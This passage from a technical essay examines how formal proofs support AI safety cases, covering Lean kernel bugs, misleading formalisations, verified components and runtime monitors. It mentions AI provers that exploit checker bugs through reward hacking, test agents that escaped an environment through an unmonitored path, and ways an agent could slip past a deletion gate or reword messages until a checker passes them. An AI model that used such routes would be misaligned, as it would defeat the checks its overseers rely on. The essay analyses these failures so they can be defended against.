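| Fixed | Found by | Fault | What exploiting it takes | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
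| 22 July | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | missing check on the values of certain definitions | a malicious program in the kernel's process | comparator unaffected |
| 28 July | Kumar | missing check on certain nested data types | a malicious program, which need not share the kernel's process | comparator affected, nanoda not |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI models | a cache whose answers depended on the order of earlier questions | specially constructed input | nanoda caught both known exploits |
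| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI models | a check that the kernel skipped for some types | specially constructed input | nanoda affected, the independent kernel lean4lean believed not to be |
| 14 September | Selsam, with OpenAI models | a counter in the runtime's memory management that could overflow | specially constructed input | kernels not built on Lean's runtime unaffected |

Like the fault that testers of lean-zip found, the overflow is in the runtime, not the kernel's logic. Version 4.34.0 also requires a newer release of GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large whole numbers, because bugs in older releases can make Lean unsound in rare cases.

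The release notes do not give the dates of the kernel bug reports, so it is unclear how quickly the developers fixed the bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives times for a related fault outside the kernel. For extreme inputs, the compiled version of a string function gave a different answer from its logical definition, and the company used this mismatch to write a very short "proof" of the theorem. A developer proposed a fix for the memory fault about 90 minutes after the report, and the team merged it about 90 minutes later. Another developer fixed the rest within five days.

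### Honest and adversarial authors

All five bugs in the table take deliberate effort to exploit. Lean's developers say the September bugs matter for proofs from untrusted sources, but not for a project that checks only its own code. The checker would accept a false proof written in good faith only if a mistake in the proof happened to trigger a bug, which is very unlikely.

AI provers are harder to classify. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) asked what the Lean community should require from people who claim to have proved a famous conjecture. In the discussion that followed, Timothy Chow listed several kinds of adversary, including a state that wants others to trust its encryption scheme and an AI model that has no malicious intent but is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs. He recommended that anyone checking proofs decide in advance which adversaries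 to defend against.

An AI prover has already exploited a bug of this kind. Niels Voss recalled in Rute's thread that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2 were invalid because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, which let a failed search close a goal without a warning. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so it can teach a prover to exploit the checker, as the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments learned to cheat on coding tests.

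One defence is to replay the proof in isolation. Lean saves the finished proof object, and a separate process that runs none of the author's code checks it. Replaying defeats a malicious metaprogram that has to share a process with the kernel, such as the one Hulin's bug requires. It did not stop Kumar's exploit, because the proof object itself was bad.

Comparator also checks that the theorem statement hasn't been changed. A trusted person writes the theorem in a *challenge file*, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves that theorem.

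A second defence is to run several independent kernels. If an honest mistake has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past each of two kernels, and their bugs are unrelated, it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting past both. This calculation does not apply to an adversary, who can look for one bug in each kernel and write a proof that exploits both, as Kumar did. Two kernels can also have the same bug, as Lean's and nanoda did in September.

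The proof of the descent lemma is a few lines of algebra that any mathematician can check, so kernel bugs hardly affect confidence in it. Such bugs matter more for AI-written proofs with millions of lines that nobody has read. Checking those with several kernels makes sense, as the people who checked the Riemann proof did.

### How a checked theorem can mean less than it seems

People usually notice an error that makes a formal statement false, because nobody can prove the statement. But if an error makes the hypotheses stronger or the conclusion weaker, the statement remains true and the kernel accepts its proof.

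A mistranslated definition can have this effect. In an example from *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026), an AI formalises "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number. Lean treats 3/2 as whole-number division, which rounds down, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1. The same mistake could make a theorem about training true but useless. If the step size is 1/L and L is the whole number 10, the step size rounds down to 0. The loss then does not rise, but only because the parameters never move.

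Such errors are common. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations, in which mismatched definitions were the most common fault. They also cite Boris Alexeev, who ran into many errors while formalising Paul Erdős's problems, including mixed-up variables and missing assumptions that mathematicians leave implicit.

An added axiom is easier to spot, because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's theorem, it lists the three standard axioms and a fourth, that the result of compiled code is correct. An axiom may be reasonable if it states a known theorem that is too hard to formalise, but Rute estimates that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

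The hypotheses can also contain the conclusion, as in this artificial example:

```lean
structure SafeRun where
  loss : ℕ → ℝ
  decreases : ∀ k, loss (k + 1) ≤ loss k

theorem safe_run_never_gets_worse (r : SafeRun) (k : ℕ) :
    r.loss (k + 1) ≤ r.loss k :=
  r.decreases k
```

A `SafeRun` is a sequence of losses together with a proof that they never rise, so the theorem that its losses never rise only restates part of the definition. Bundling assumptions is fine in itself. Optlib does it for gradient descent, but its bundle contains a smooth gradient and an update rule, and proving from these that the loss falls takes work. A reader who sees only the name `SafeRun` and the theorem can't tell whether the definition already assumes the conclusion.

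Finally, the hypotheses may contradict each other, in which case they imply every conclusion. Some may not appear next to the theorem, because Lean lets an author declare variables and assumptions once, earlier in the file, and attaches them to later theorems that use them. Rute mentions inconsistent variables as a simple way to make a worthless proof look convincing. The command `#print axioms` doesn't list hypotheses, so it does not reveal the contradiction.

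### Strongly convex losses with bounded gradients

Contradictory hypotheses can look quite natural. The stability bound of 2G²/(μn) assumes a μ-strongly convex loss whose gradient never has length more than G, and these two hypotheses are compatible only on a bounded set. The proof is short. Strong convexity implies that, for any two points x and y,

(∇f(x) − ∇f(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ‖x − y‖².

The two gradients have length at most G, so they differ by at most 2G, and the left side is at most 2G‖x − y‖. Dividing both sides by μ‖x − y‖ gives

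‖x − y‖ ≤ 2G/μ.

So no two points are more than 2G/μ apart, which is false if the parameters can be any real numbers.

No loss function is both strongly convex and Lipschitz on the whole space, so a theorem that assumes both there would be true whether it concluded that SGD reaches the minimum in one step or that it never does. If someone formalised the stability bound and forgot to restrict it to a bounded set, Lean would accept the proof and `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual. The theorem would still seem to guarantee a small generalisation gap.

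To guard against this, the author can prove in Lean that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses. For the correct version of the stability bound, let the parameter stay between −1 and 1 and let every example have the loss x²/2. This loss has μ = 1, and its gradient x has absolute value at most 1, so G = 1. The interval has length 2, which is exactly the maximum allowed, 2G/μ. Without the interval, the gradient x would exceed any proposed G, and no other loss would satisfy all the hypotheses either.

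The instance must not be too simple, because a trivial one can satisfy faulty hypotheses. The faulty definition of L-smoothness in Zhang and Shum's earlier version still allowed functions with a constant gradient, so a straight line would have passed this test. Similarly, a theorem that covers any number of parameters also covers zero parameters, where the space is a single point and even the impossible pair of hypotheses holds. A good instance resembles the theorem's intended use. For a theorem about regularised training, the ridge-regression mail filter would be a good choice.

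Proving `False` from the hypotheses shows that they conflict, but failing to prove it shows very little, because the conflict may just be hard to find. Constructing an instance that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that they are consistent, if Lean itself is sound.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in Lean

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if it maximises an expected value. The preferences are about *lotteries*, each of which gives every possible outcome a probability. The conditions are:

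- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q as good as r, then p is at least as good as r;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one the agent prefers;
- continuity: small changes in probability do not cause sudden jumps in preference.

The theorem states that some *utility function* then assigns a number to each outcome, and that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

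*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean proof of this theorem and describes it as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, among other uses. The problem starts with the continuity condition. Let mix(p, r, α) be the lottery that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. As printed, the condition applies whenever p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r. It requires some α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that mix(p, r, α) is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than mix(p, r, β).

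If p and q are both a guaranteed car and r is nothing, the condition requires some gamble between a car and nothing to be strictly better than a guaranteed car. But Li also proves from independence that if p is strictly better than r, it is strictly better than every such mixture of the two. These requirements contradict each other, so an agent that satisfies all the printed conditions can't strictly prefer any lottery to any other. The main theorem is true, but it covers only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries, which a constant utility function can describe.

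The usual condition requires p to be strictly better than q and q strictly better than r, which rules out the case p = q. Li's own numerical example assumes these strict preferences. The repair looks easy, since a lottery q that ties with p or r just needs separate treatment. The code may also have changed since the paper appeared. Some results are unaffected, such as the theorem that an agent who maximises expected utility satisfies independence.

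A well-chosen example would have exposed the fault in the continuity axiom. With a utility of 1 for the car and 0 for getting nothing, the axiom as printed would require a mixture with an expected utility above 1. Li writes that the experiments checked that utility-based preferences satisfy all the axioms, but the printed theorem covers only independence. The sample agent in the paper's code does not reveal the fault either, because it answers "yes" whenever asked whether one lottery is at least as good as another. It is therefore indifferent between all lotteries and satisfies the faulty axiom.

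The differences between prose and code are larger in the part about AI.

| What the prose claims | What the printed Lean contains |
|---|---|
| The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes | For any lottery with a chance of catastrophe, some lottery is at least as good. The same lottery always qualifies. |
| The AI respects clear human preferences | If humans rank q above everything they rank p above, the AI ranks p at least as high as q. This is backwards if both relations list the better lottery first. |
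| Reward models learned under specified conditions provably have complete and transitive preferences | An axiom asserts this without proof. |
| Safe exploration preserves the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms | The lemma restates one of its hypotheses, and covers only completeness and transitivity. |
| Safe exploration has bounded regret | The listing contains no definition of regret and no theorem about it. |
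| Verified code computes a utility function from preferences | A placeholder returns 0 for every outcome. |

An AI that is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes, meets every condition in the paper's definition of aligned preferences.

The axiom about reward models also appears to be inconsistent. A reward model in the code includes a preference relation, which by default comes from the learned utilities, but a user can replace it. Suppose a user replaces it with a relation that holds only for the single comparison in a small dataset. The axiom implies that this relation ranks every pair of lotteries, which it does not, so `False` can be proved. If users could not replace the relation, the axiom's claim would have a short proof and would not need to be assumed.

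Li labels several of these pieces in the code as placeholders or simplifications, and the printed proof of the main theorem doesn't use them. But in the prose, Li promises safety certificates that hold "with mathematical certainty rather than empirical confidence", which the printed code doesn't support.

Even a perfect formalisation would add little to an argument that an AI is aligned. The theorem is about whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not which outcomes it prefers, so an agent that always prefers the more catastrophic outcome can satisfy all the conditions.

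### Narrowing what people must read

Someone has to read the formal statement and every definition that affects its meaning. In a large project, those definitions can be hard to find among thousands of lemmas. Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas displays a project's definitions and theorems as a network, and its Lean Compass feature selects the ones a reader needs to check.

If a theorem's statement uses a wrong definition, the theorem may not mean what it seems to mean. A lemma used only in the proof doesn't affect the theorem's meaning, and even if the lemma means something other than what its author intended, the kernel has still checked the proof. Compass therefore starts from the theorem's statement and ignores anything that appears only in a theorem's proof. When it reaches a definition, it follows everything in it, because the body of a definition determines its meaning. It also lists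 every axiom in the project.

Yanahama and Sannai tested this on selected theorems from six projects, counting how many of each theorem's dependencies a person still had to read.

| Project | Subject | Theorems | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeNumberTheoremAnd | prime numbers | 8 | 99% |
| Carleson | Fourier series | 9 | 96.2% |
| Brownian Motion | probability | 5 | 94.4% |
| PhysLib | theoretical physics | 5 | 69.0% |
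| FLT (Buzzard's project) | Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 | 59.8% |
| XMSS | digital signatures | 5 | 27.3% |

For the classical form of Carleson's theorem, the list shrank from 1,963 items to 5. Lists made up mostly of lemmas shrank the most, and lists made up mostly of definitions, such as the one for XMSS, shrank the least. A formal claim about an AI system would need definitions of the model, its inputs, its environment and the behaviour it must avoid, so XMSS is probably a better guide than Carleson's theorem.

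The evaluation counts items and does not measure how long people take to read them. It also treats Mathlib and Lean's standard library as correct. A reader can still miss errors in a short list. For Li's main theorem, for example, Compass would keep the structure that contains the continuity condition, but the reader would still have to try the case p = q.

Chow pointed out in Rute's thread that a claimed proof of a well-known conjecture is much easier to check than a lemma from a new paper. Many people have already examined formal statements of famous conjectures. For a new lemma, an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the prose, even if the author is honest and helpful. Most lemmas in a safety argument would be new in the same way.

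### Where risk remains after a proof

A proof can show that a program is safe, meaning that no input ever makes it break a stated rule, whereas tests cover only some inputs. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) argue that such a proof moves the risk to the checker, the theory behind it, the definitions, and the fit between the model and the deployed system.

The checker must accept only valid proofs. This is also a claim about every possible input, so no number of failed attacks can prove it. Kang and Kim list three remedies: rechecking proofs with an independent checker, proving the kernel correct in another theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to read. After eight soundness bugs in eight weeks, it would be surprising if none remained. But each bug fix protects everyone who uses Lean, and the known bugs require deliberate exploitation.

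The theory, meaning Lean's logic and its axioms, must be consistent. If it is, any claim it proves that a program never breaks a rule is true. If some run did break the rule, that run would be finite, so the theory could also prove, step by step, that the rule is broken, which would be a contradiction. The descent lemma isn't a claim of this form, because it is about functions on the real numbers, so it relies on the stronger assumption that the theory proves only true statements. By a theorem of Gödel, no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. But this is the least worrying of the four, because all of Lean's mathematics relies on the same theory.

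The definitions must express what people mean by safety. If a violation is defined so narrowly that no program can commit one, every program can be proved safe. Kang and Kim write that all proofs can share everything on their list except the fit with the deployed system. This is true of Mathlib's definition of a gradient, but much less true of "harmful advice" or "escape from the test environment", which someone has to define again for each system and each use.

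The last condition is that the deployed system can't do anything that its formal model rules out. Kang and Kim trace the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment to a failure of this kind. No proof inside the theory can establish that the condition holds, because that is a fact about the world. Pure mathematics doesn't have this problem, because its theorems don't have to describe a deployed system.

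The list is useful, but it leaves out hypotheses that depend on measured values. Kang and Kim assume that the safety proof uses no recorded facts about the system, and they treat any argument that uses such facts as an argument from tests. The descent and contraction lemmas need numbers such as L and μ, which for a real network usually come from measurements. Suppose engineers measure L = 20 and choose a step size of 0.09, which is below the limit of 2/20 = 0.1. If the true value is 25, the limit is 0.08, and the loss can rise even if the kernel, the theory and the definitions are correct and the program runs as modelled.

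## Does a verified component make the system safe?

Like a theorem that uses a measured L, a verified component depends on assumptions that its proof doesn't establish, such as that its inputs are accurate and that other programs behave correctly. If those assumptions are false, the system can be unsafe even when the component works exactly as specified.

### The assume-guarantee rule

In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each component is specified to guarantee something about its outputs if an assumption about its inputs holds. Proving a theorem about the whole system requires *discharging* every assumption, either by deriving it from another component's guarantee or by establishing it as a fact about the environment. A chain of lemmas needs the same matching, but components, unlike the lemmas, run at the same time and can depend on each other.

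Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. A camera system estimates this distance as y, and a controller then steers so that the new distance is x − 0.5y. The two components have these specifications:

- Camera: whenever the car is within 1 m of the centre, y is within 0.3 m of x.
- Controller: if y is always within 0.3 m of x, the car eventually comes within 1 m of the centre and stays there.

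The controller's guarantee follows from the perturbation bound. With exact readings, each step halves the distance. A reading error of 0.3 m adds at most 0.15 m to that step, so in the limit the distance is at most 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3 m.

Concluding from these two guarantees that the car stays in its lane would be circular, because each component's assumption would rest on the other's guarantee. Suppose the car starts 2 m from the centre, where the camera can't see the lane markings and returns y = 0. The controller doesn't steer, so the car stays 2 m out forever. Both specifications are still true, because neither component's assumption holds.

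The argument is no longer circular if we add a starting condition and reason one step at a time. If the car starts within 1 m of the centre, the first reading is accurate, so after one step the car is at most 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 m from the centre. The next reading is then accurate too, and so on. The positions within 1 m of the centre form an *invariant*, a set that contains the starting state and that no step leads out of.

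This argument also assumes that nothing else moves the car. If gusts of wind push it sideways by up to 0.35 m per step, the argument still works, since 0.65 + 0.35 = 1. With gusts of 0.6 m, a car at x = 1 with a reading of y = 0.7 moves to 1.25 m. The camera may then lose the lane markings, and each further gust moves the car another 0.6 m. Facts about the two components can't justify an assumption about wind, so someone has to support it with evidence about the roads and weather in which the car will drive.

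### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version looked up its advisories in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, using less than 3 MB. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

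In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a new verifier to check ten properties of these networks. Some properties applied to many networks, so there were 171 checks in all. The verifier reported a proof in 130 of them, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. It used floating-point arithmetic, and its developers acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness. Thirty-five of the counterexamples concerned a single property about distant, slow intruders, and the researchers report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The other showed a disagreement with the lookup table, which was to be fixed by retraining.

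One property, φ₃, requires that a network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The verifier proved it for all 42 networks tested. The property covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by 3 degrees per second, so in that time it moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A network that advised "clear of conflict" here would clearly be faulty, but advising a turn comes too late to prevent a collision.

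### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids collisions. This involves a *closed loop*, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the networks' next inputs. They defined a state as unsafe if the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

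The flight model is deliberately favourable. The sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The other aircraft gets a new advisory every second and follows it immediately, turning at exactly the specified rate.

To make the problem finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They then worked backwards from the unsafe states, one second at a time, looking for a path that began outside the system's range of 60,760 feet. The first grid divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 cases. The search usually found a collision within a minute. The aircraft still collided when the researchers replayed such cases with the original networks and no rounding.

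In one case, the aircraft was flying slowly and began its turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but didn't get out of the way in time. In a more worrying case, a faster intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving out of its way when the networks commanded a turn that brought it back into the intruder's path. A system like this can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

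Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs never reaches an unsafe state if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, just below this range.

| | Katz and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| What they analysed | each network separately | the networks together with two moving aircraft |
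| Question | does every input in a region get suitable scores? | can a sequence of advisories end in a near collision? |
| Model of flight | none | constant speeds, perfect sensors, immediate turns, straight-flying intruder |
| Range covered | ten regions of inputs | all speeds and angles in the operating range |
| Result | 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples, 5 timeouts | collisions over the full range; with rounded inputs, a proof of safety at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second |

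The two sets of results are compatible. Katz and colleagues proved properties of single decisions in particular regions, and those properties still hold during the collisions. None of them forbids the turn back into the intruder's path, for example. To prove collision avoidance from properties of single decisions, someone would have to find an invariant for the pair of aircraft, meaning a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that the pair never leaves as long as the advisories are followed. Since collisions occur, no such invariant exists for the full operating range. Katz and colleagues didn't claim otherwise, and they left the question of whether the advisories prevent collisions to future work.

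The favourable assumptions weaken the proof of safety, because real intruders turn and real pilots respond late. They also make the collisions harder to dismiss, because noisy sensors or slow pilots can't have caused them. Bak and Tran report no similar analysis of the lookup table, so their results don't show whether the compression caused the collisions.

Random testing rarely finds these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same favourable assumptions. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch averaged about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. For aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million. In 150 million encounters of this second type, every collision happened with the aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or slower, so simulation alone would have suggested that faster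 aircraft were safe.

### Bugs around verified distributed systems

In software, the assumptions most likely to fail are often about the code that connects a verified program to the outside world. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found 16. None was in the implementation of the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although such protocols are notoriously difficult to implement.

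| Where the bugs were | Number | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | servers crash, lose data or return wrong results |
| Verification tools | 3 | an incorrect program passes verification, or verification can't run |
| Specifications | 2 | a faulty implementation could pass verification |

The connecting code was often only a few hundred lines long, but it had to satisfy the verified code's assumptions about the network, the disk and the machine. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network duplicated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value.

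Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. Its code erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two operations lost data. Another bug arose in code generated from Verdi's verified part, whose proof did not cover memory limits. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader (the server that coordinates the others) had to list the missing entries. The function that did this used up the memory reserved for nested calls and crashed the leader.

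IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its shim layer, but its specification had a gap. Networks can deliver the same request twice, so the program had code to ignore repeats. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers confirmed that the specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, though they did not consider that requirement part of their definition of correctness.

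These results support verification, since the hardest parts of the programs seem to have been right. They also suggest testing the interfaces. The researchers' testing tools concentrate there and detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool deliberately damages the program and checks whether verification then fails. If a damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. The study covered only three research prototypes, so 11 out of 16 is not a reliable estimate for verified software in general. But testers of lean-zip found a similar pattern, with faults only outside the proved code.

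### Perception contracts

Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image that a learned sensor, such as a camera with a neural network, might receive. Assume-guarantee methods are therefore not a complete or straightforward solution for vision-based systems, according to *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). A *perception contract* replaces the missing specification with a bound on the sensor's error. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour, so a driver who keeps the reading 5 below the speed limit never speeds.

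Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give the exact definition. A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted readings, and must meet two conditions over a stated range of states and environments:

- *conformance*: the sensor's actual reading in state x is always in M(x);
- *correctness*: the system meets its safety requirement whichever readings in M(x) it receives.

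If the range includes every state the real system reaches, the two conditions together imply that the real system is safe. For the car, M(x) contains the readings from x − 0.3 to x + 0.3. The camera's specification gives conformance, and the step-by-step argument gives correctness.

Li and colleagues argue that their method is not circular, even though it needs an estimate of the reachable states before proving where the system can go, because a very rough outer limit is enough to start with. The contract can then prove a much stronger requirement. They applied the method in simulation to an aircraft landing from 2,300 metres away and to a drone flying through gates. Their algorithm narrows the range of lighting and other conditions until it finds either a contract that proves safety or a counterexample. It can therefore identify dangerous conditions, such as a sun low on the horizon.

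Correctness can be proved, but conformance to a contract has to be estimated from samples. Suppose 10,000 random tests all satisfy a contract. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 98.1% of readings from the same source conform. This calculation is valid only if the contract was fixed before the tests. The algorithm as printed fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, so the calculation needs a fresh set of samples.

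Even with a high conformance rate, there can be a large risk that the safety theorem won't cover a whole journey, because it requires every reading to conform. If each reading has a 99.9% chance of conforming and the readings are independent, the chance that 1,000 readings all conform is only 37%. Once a reading falls outside the contract, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the rest of the run. The system may still be safe, since the proof allows for the worst readings in M(x) and one bad reading may do no harm.

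*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts while the car is driving. Given a reading, the program finds the set of true states that could have produced it and acts on the most dangerous one. In the lane example, a reading of y = 0.5 could come from any position between 0.2 and 0.8 m, so the controller would steer as if the car were at 0.8 m. The paper's theorem guarantees safety if the set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others.

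They tested this in a driving simulator, with three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect information, the car was safe in all 54 combinations. With learned perception, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 with bad weather. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the time to finish them by an average of 2.8%. In each of the 12 remaining failures, the logs showed that the true state had fallen outside the predicted set.

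The program used another neural network to learn these sets from about 5,000 examples. On test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. So the theorem probably doesn't cover all 33 successes either, but the correction seems useful even when the guarantee doesn't hold.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Another approach is to test a proof's assumptions during operation. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, starts from a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings that has already been proved safe. It derives a *run-time monitor* from the model, which checks consecutive measurements. It also proves that the model allows any step that passes the check. As long as every step passes, the safety theorem covers what the machine has done so far. If a check fails, the machine no longer fits the model, and a fallback such as braking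 has to take over.

For the car, the monitor can compare each new position with the predicted x − 0.5y. If they differ by more than 0.35 m, the wind is stronger than the proof allows. But in the earlier example, the first gust of 0.6 m took the car from 1 m to 1.25 m, so a monitor that checks only the resulting position would detect the gust too late. The monitor has to trigger the fallback while there is still enough room for it to work, for example when the car is 0.7 m from the centre. Even this requires a limit on how strong a gust can be.

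A monitor also depends on its own measurements. If the car's monitor has only the camera's readings, each wrong by up to 0.3 m, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.6 m, which is more than the 0.35 m effect of wind that the monitor has to detect. The monitor would need a more accurate source, such as a separate sensor, and the proof would then assume that this sensor works.

Training programs can also use monitors, such as the Armijo test. The fallback there is simple because the program can discard the step and try a smaller one, whereas a moving car can't return to its previous position.

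### What would play these roles for a language-model agent?

An *agent* built on a language model can run commands, send messages and use websites. To apply the same methods to an agent, engineers need a counterpart for each part of the car example.

| Part of the argument | Car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | distance from the lane centre | files, accounts, messages sent, and what people now believe |
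| Invariant | the car is within 1 m of the centre | for example, no file outside the project folder has changed |
| Model of how actions change the state | physics | fairly good for an operating system, poor for people |
| Limit on perception errors | readings are within 0.3 m | no obvious measure of how wrong a reading of an email is |
| Fallback | brake | stop the agent and withdraw its passwords |

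The most promising cases are narrow rules about actions. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. For example, a small verified program, called a *gate*, could receive every request to delete a file and allow only those inside the project folder. The guarantee that the gate blocks all other requests doesn't depend on the model's training or its goals.

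The gate's proof still depends on assumptions. Most operating systems allow links, so a name inside the project folder can lead to a file somewhere else. If the gate checks only the name, its proof assumes no such links exist, and an agent that can create links can make that assumption false. An agent may also look for ways around a gate that blocks its task, whereas the wind in the car example doesn't respond to the controller.

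The gate must also be on every route. If the agent can run its own scripts, one could delete files without sending a request to the gate. Kang and Kim point out that in July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped from a validated environment through a path that its monitor did not cover. If engineers can list all the routes, they can check each one, though the list has to match the deployed system. If they can't list them all, they have to prove that no other route exists.

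Rules about the content of messages are much harder. A gate can limit who receives an agent's emails, but the agent can still send harmful advice to a permitted recipient. Bloomfield and Rushby note that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check for in general-purpose agents. Ordinary software can check some results, such as whether a travel booking stays within a budget, but for many others the checker would itself need to be an AI model.

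A checking model would need something like a perception contract, such as a limit on how often it misses harmful messages. Engineers could estimate this from samples, as Li and colleagues do for cameras. But the estimate would apply only to messages like those in the samples, and an attacker or the agent itself could keep rewording a message until it passed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checkers that differ from the models they monitor. This helps if the two models make different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may well make the same ones.

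Engineers could also monitor whether an agent's actions have the effects that their model predicts. If a command is supposed to change only one file, a program can compare the folder before and after and stop the agent if anything else in it has changed. The program can restore a file from a copy, but some effects can't be undone, such as an email that someone has already read.

Even stopping the agent is not always safe. If the agent has deleted the old version of a file but not yet written the new one, stopping it loses data, as a crash did in Verdi. Engineers would therefore have to specify which actions the fallback may interrupt and make sure the agent can't leave the others half finished.

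## What weight can a lemma carry in a safety case?

A safety case for an agent behind a verified gate has to combine the gate's proof with evidence that the proof's assumptions hold. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aerospace, car making and healthcare have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case does not have to show that nothing can go wrong.

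### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called *claims, arguments, evidence*, which breaks one top-level claim about the system into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains the notation clearly.

For example, suppose a company tests one copy of the ridge-regression mail filter. It then trains another copy on the same data from a different starting point, and puts that copy into use. It claims that the new copy's average error in use will be close to the old copy's average error in the tests. This follows from three premises:

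- Curvature: the curvatures of the training objective lie between 0.01 and 2.01.
- Rounding: no training step is off by more than 0.000001.
- Mail: the emails in use come from the same source as the test emails.

A step size of 0.5 gives a contraction factor of 0.995. The perturbation bound then implies that the weights of the two copies differ by at most 2 × 0.000001/0.005 = 0.0004, so their scores for any email differ by less than 0.001. The mail premise then extends the test result to the emails in use.

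| Element | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | a statement that the case must support | the new copy's average error in use will be close to the test result |
| Argument | explains why the smaller claims, or the evidence, are enough | the perturbation bound |
| Evidence | supports a claim with data, calculations or proofs | the curvature calculation, an analysis of rounding, a sample of recent emails |
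| Side-claim | justifies an argument that is not purely logical | average error is a good measure of the filter's safety |
| Defeater | a possible fact that would undermine the evidence | attackers have started to use the accounts of known senders |

A theorem enters a safety case as an argument, with its hypotheses as the smaller claims and its conclusion as the larger claim they support. Buhl and colleagues call this a *deductive decomposition*. It needs no side-claim to justify the inference, because the smaller claims logically imply the larger one. Another kind of argument, *substitution*, replaces a claim with one that is easier to support, such as "the filter is safe" with "the filter's average error is low". Substitution always needs a side-claim, which no theorem about training can provide.

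Some published safety case examples leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a template in which evidence is offered as direct support for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument, a reader can't tell what else has to be true for the evidence to support the claim.

### The arithmetic of three premises

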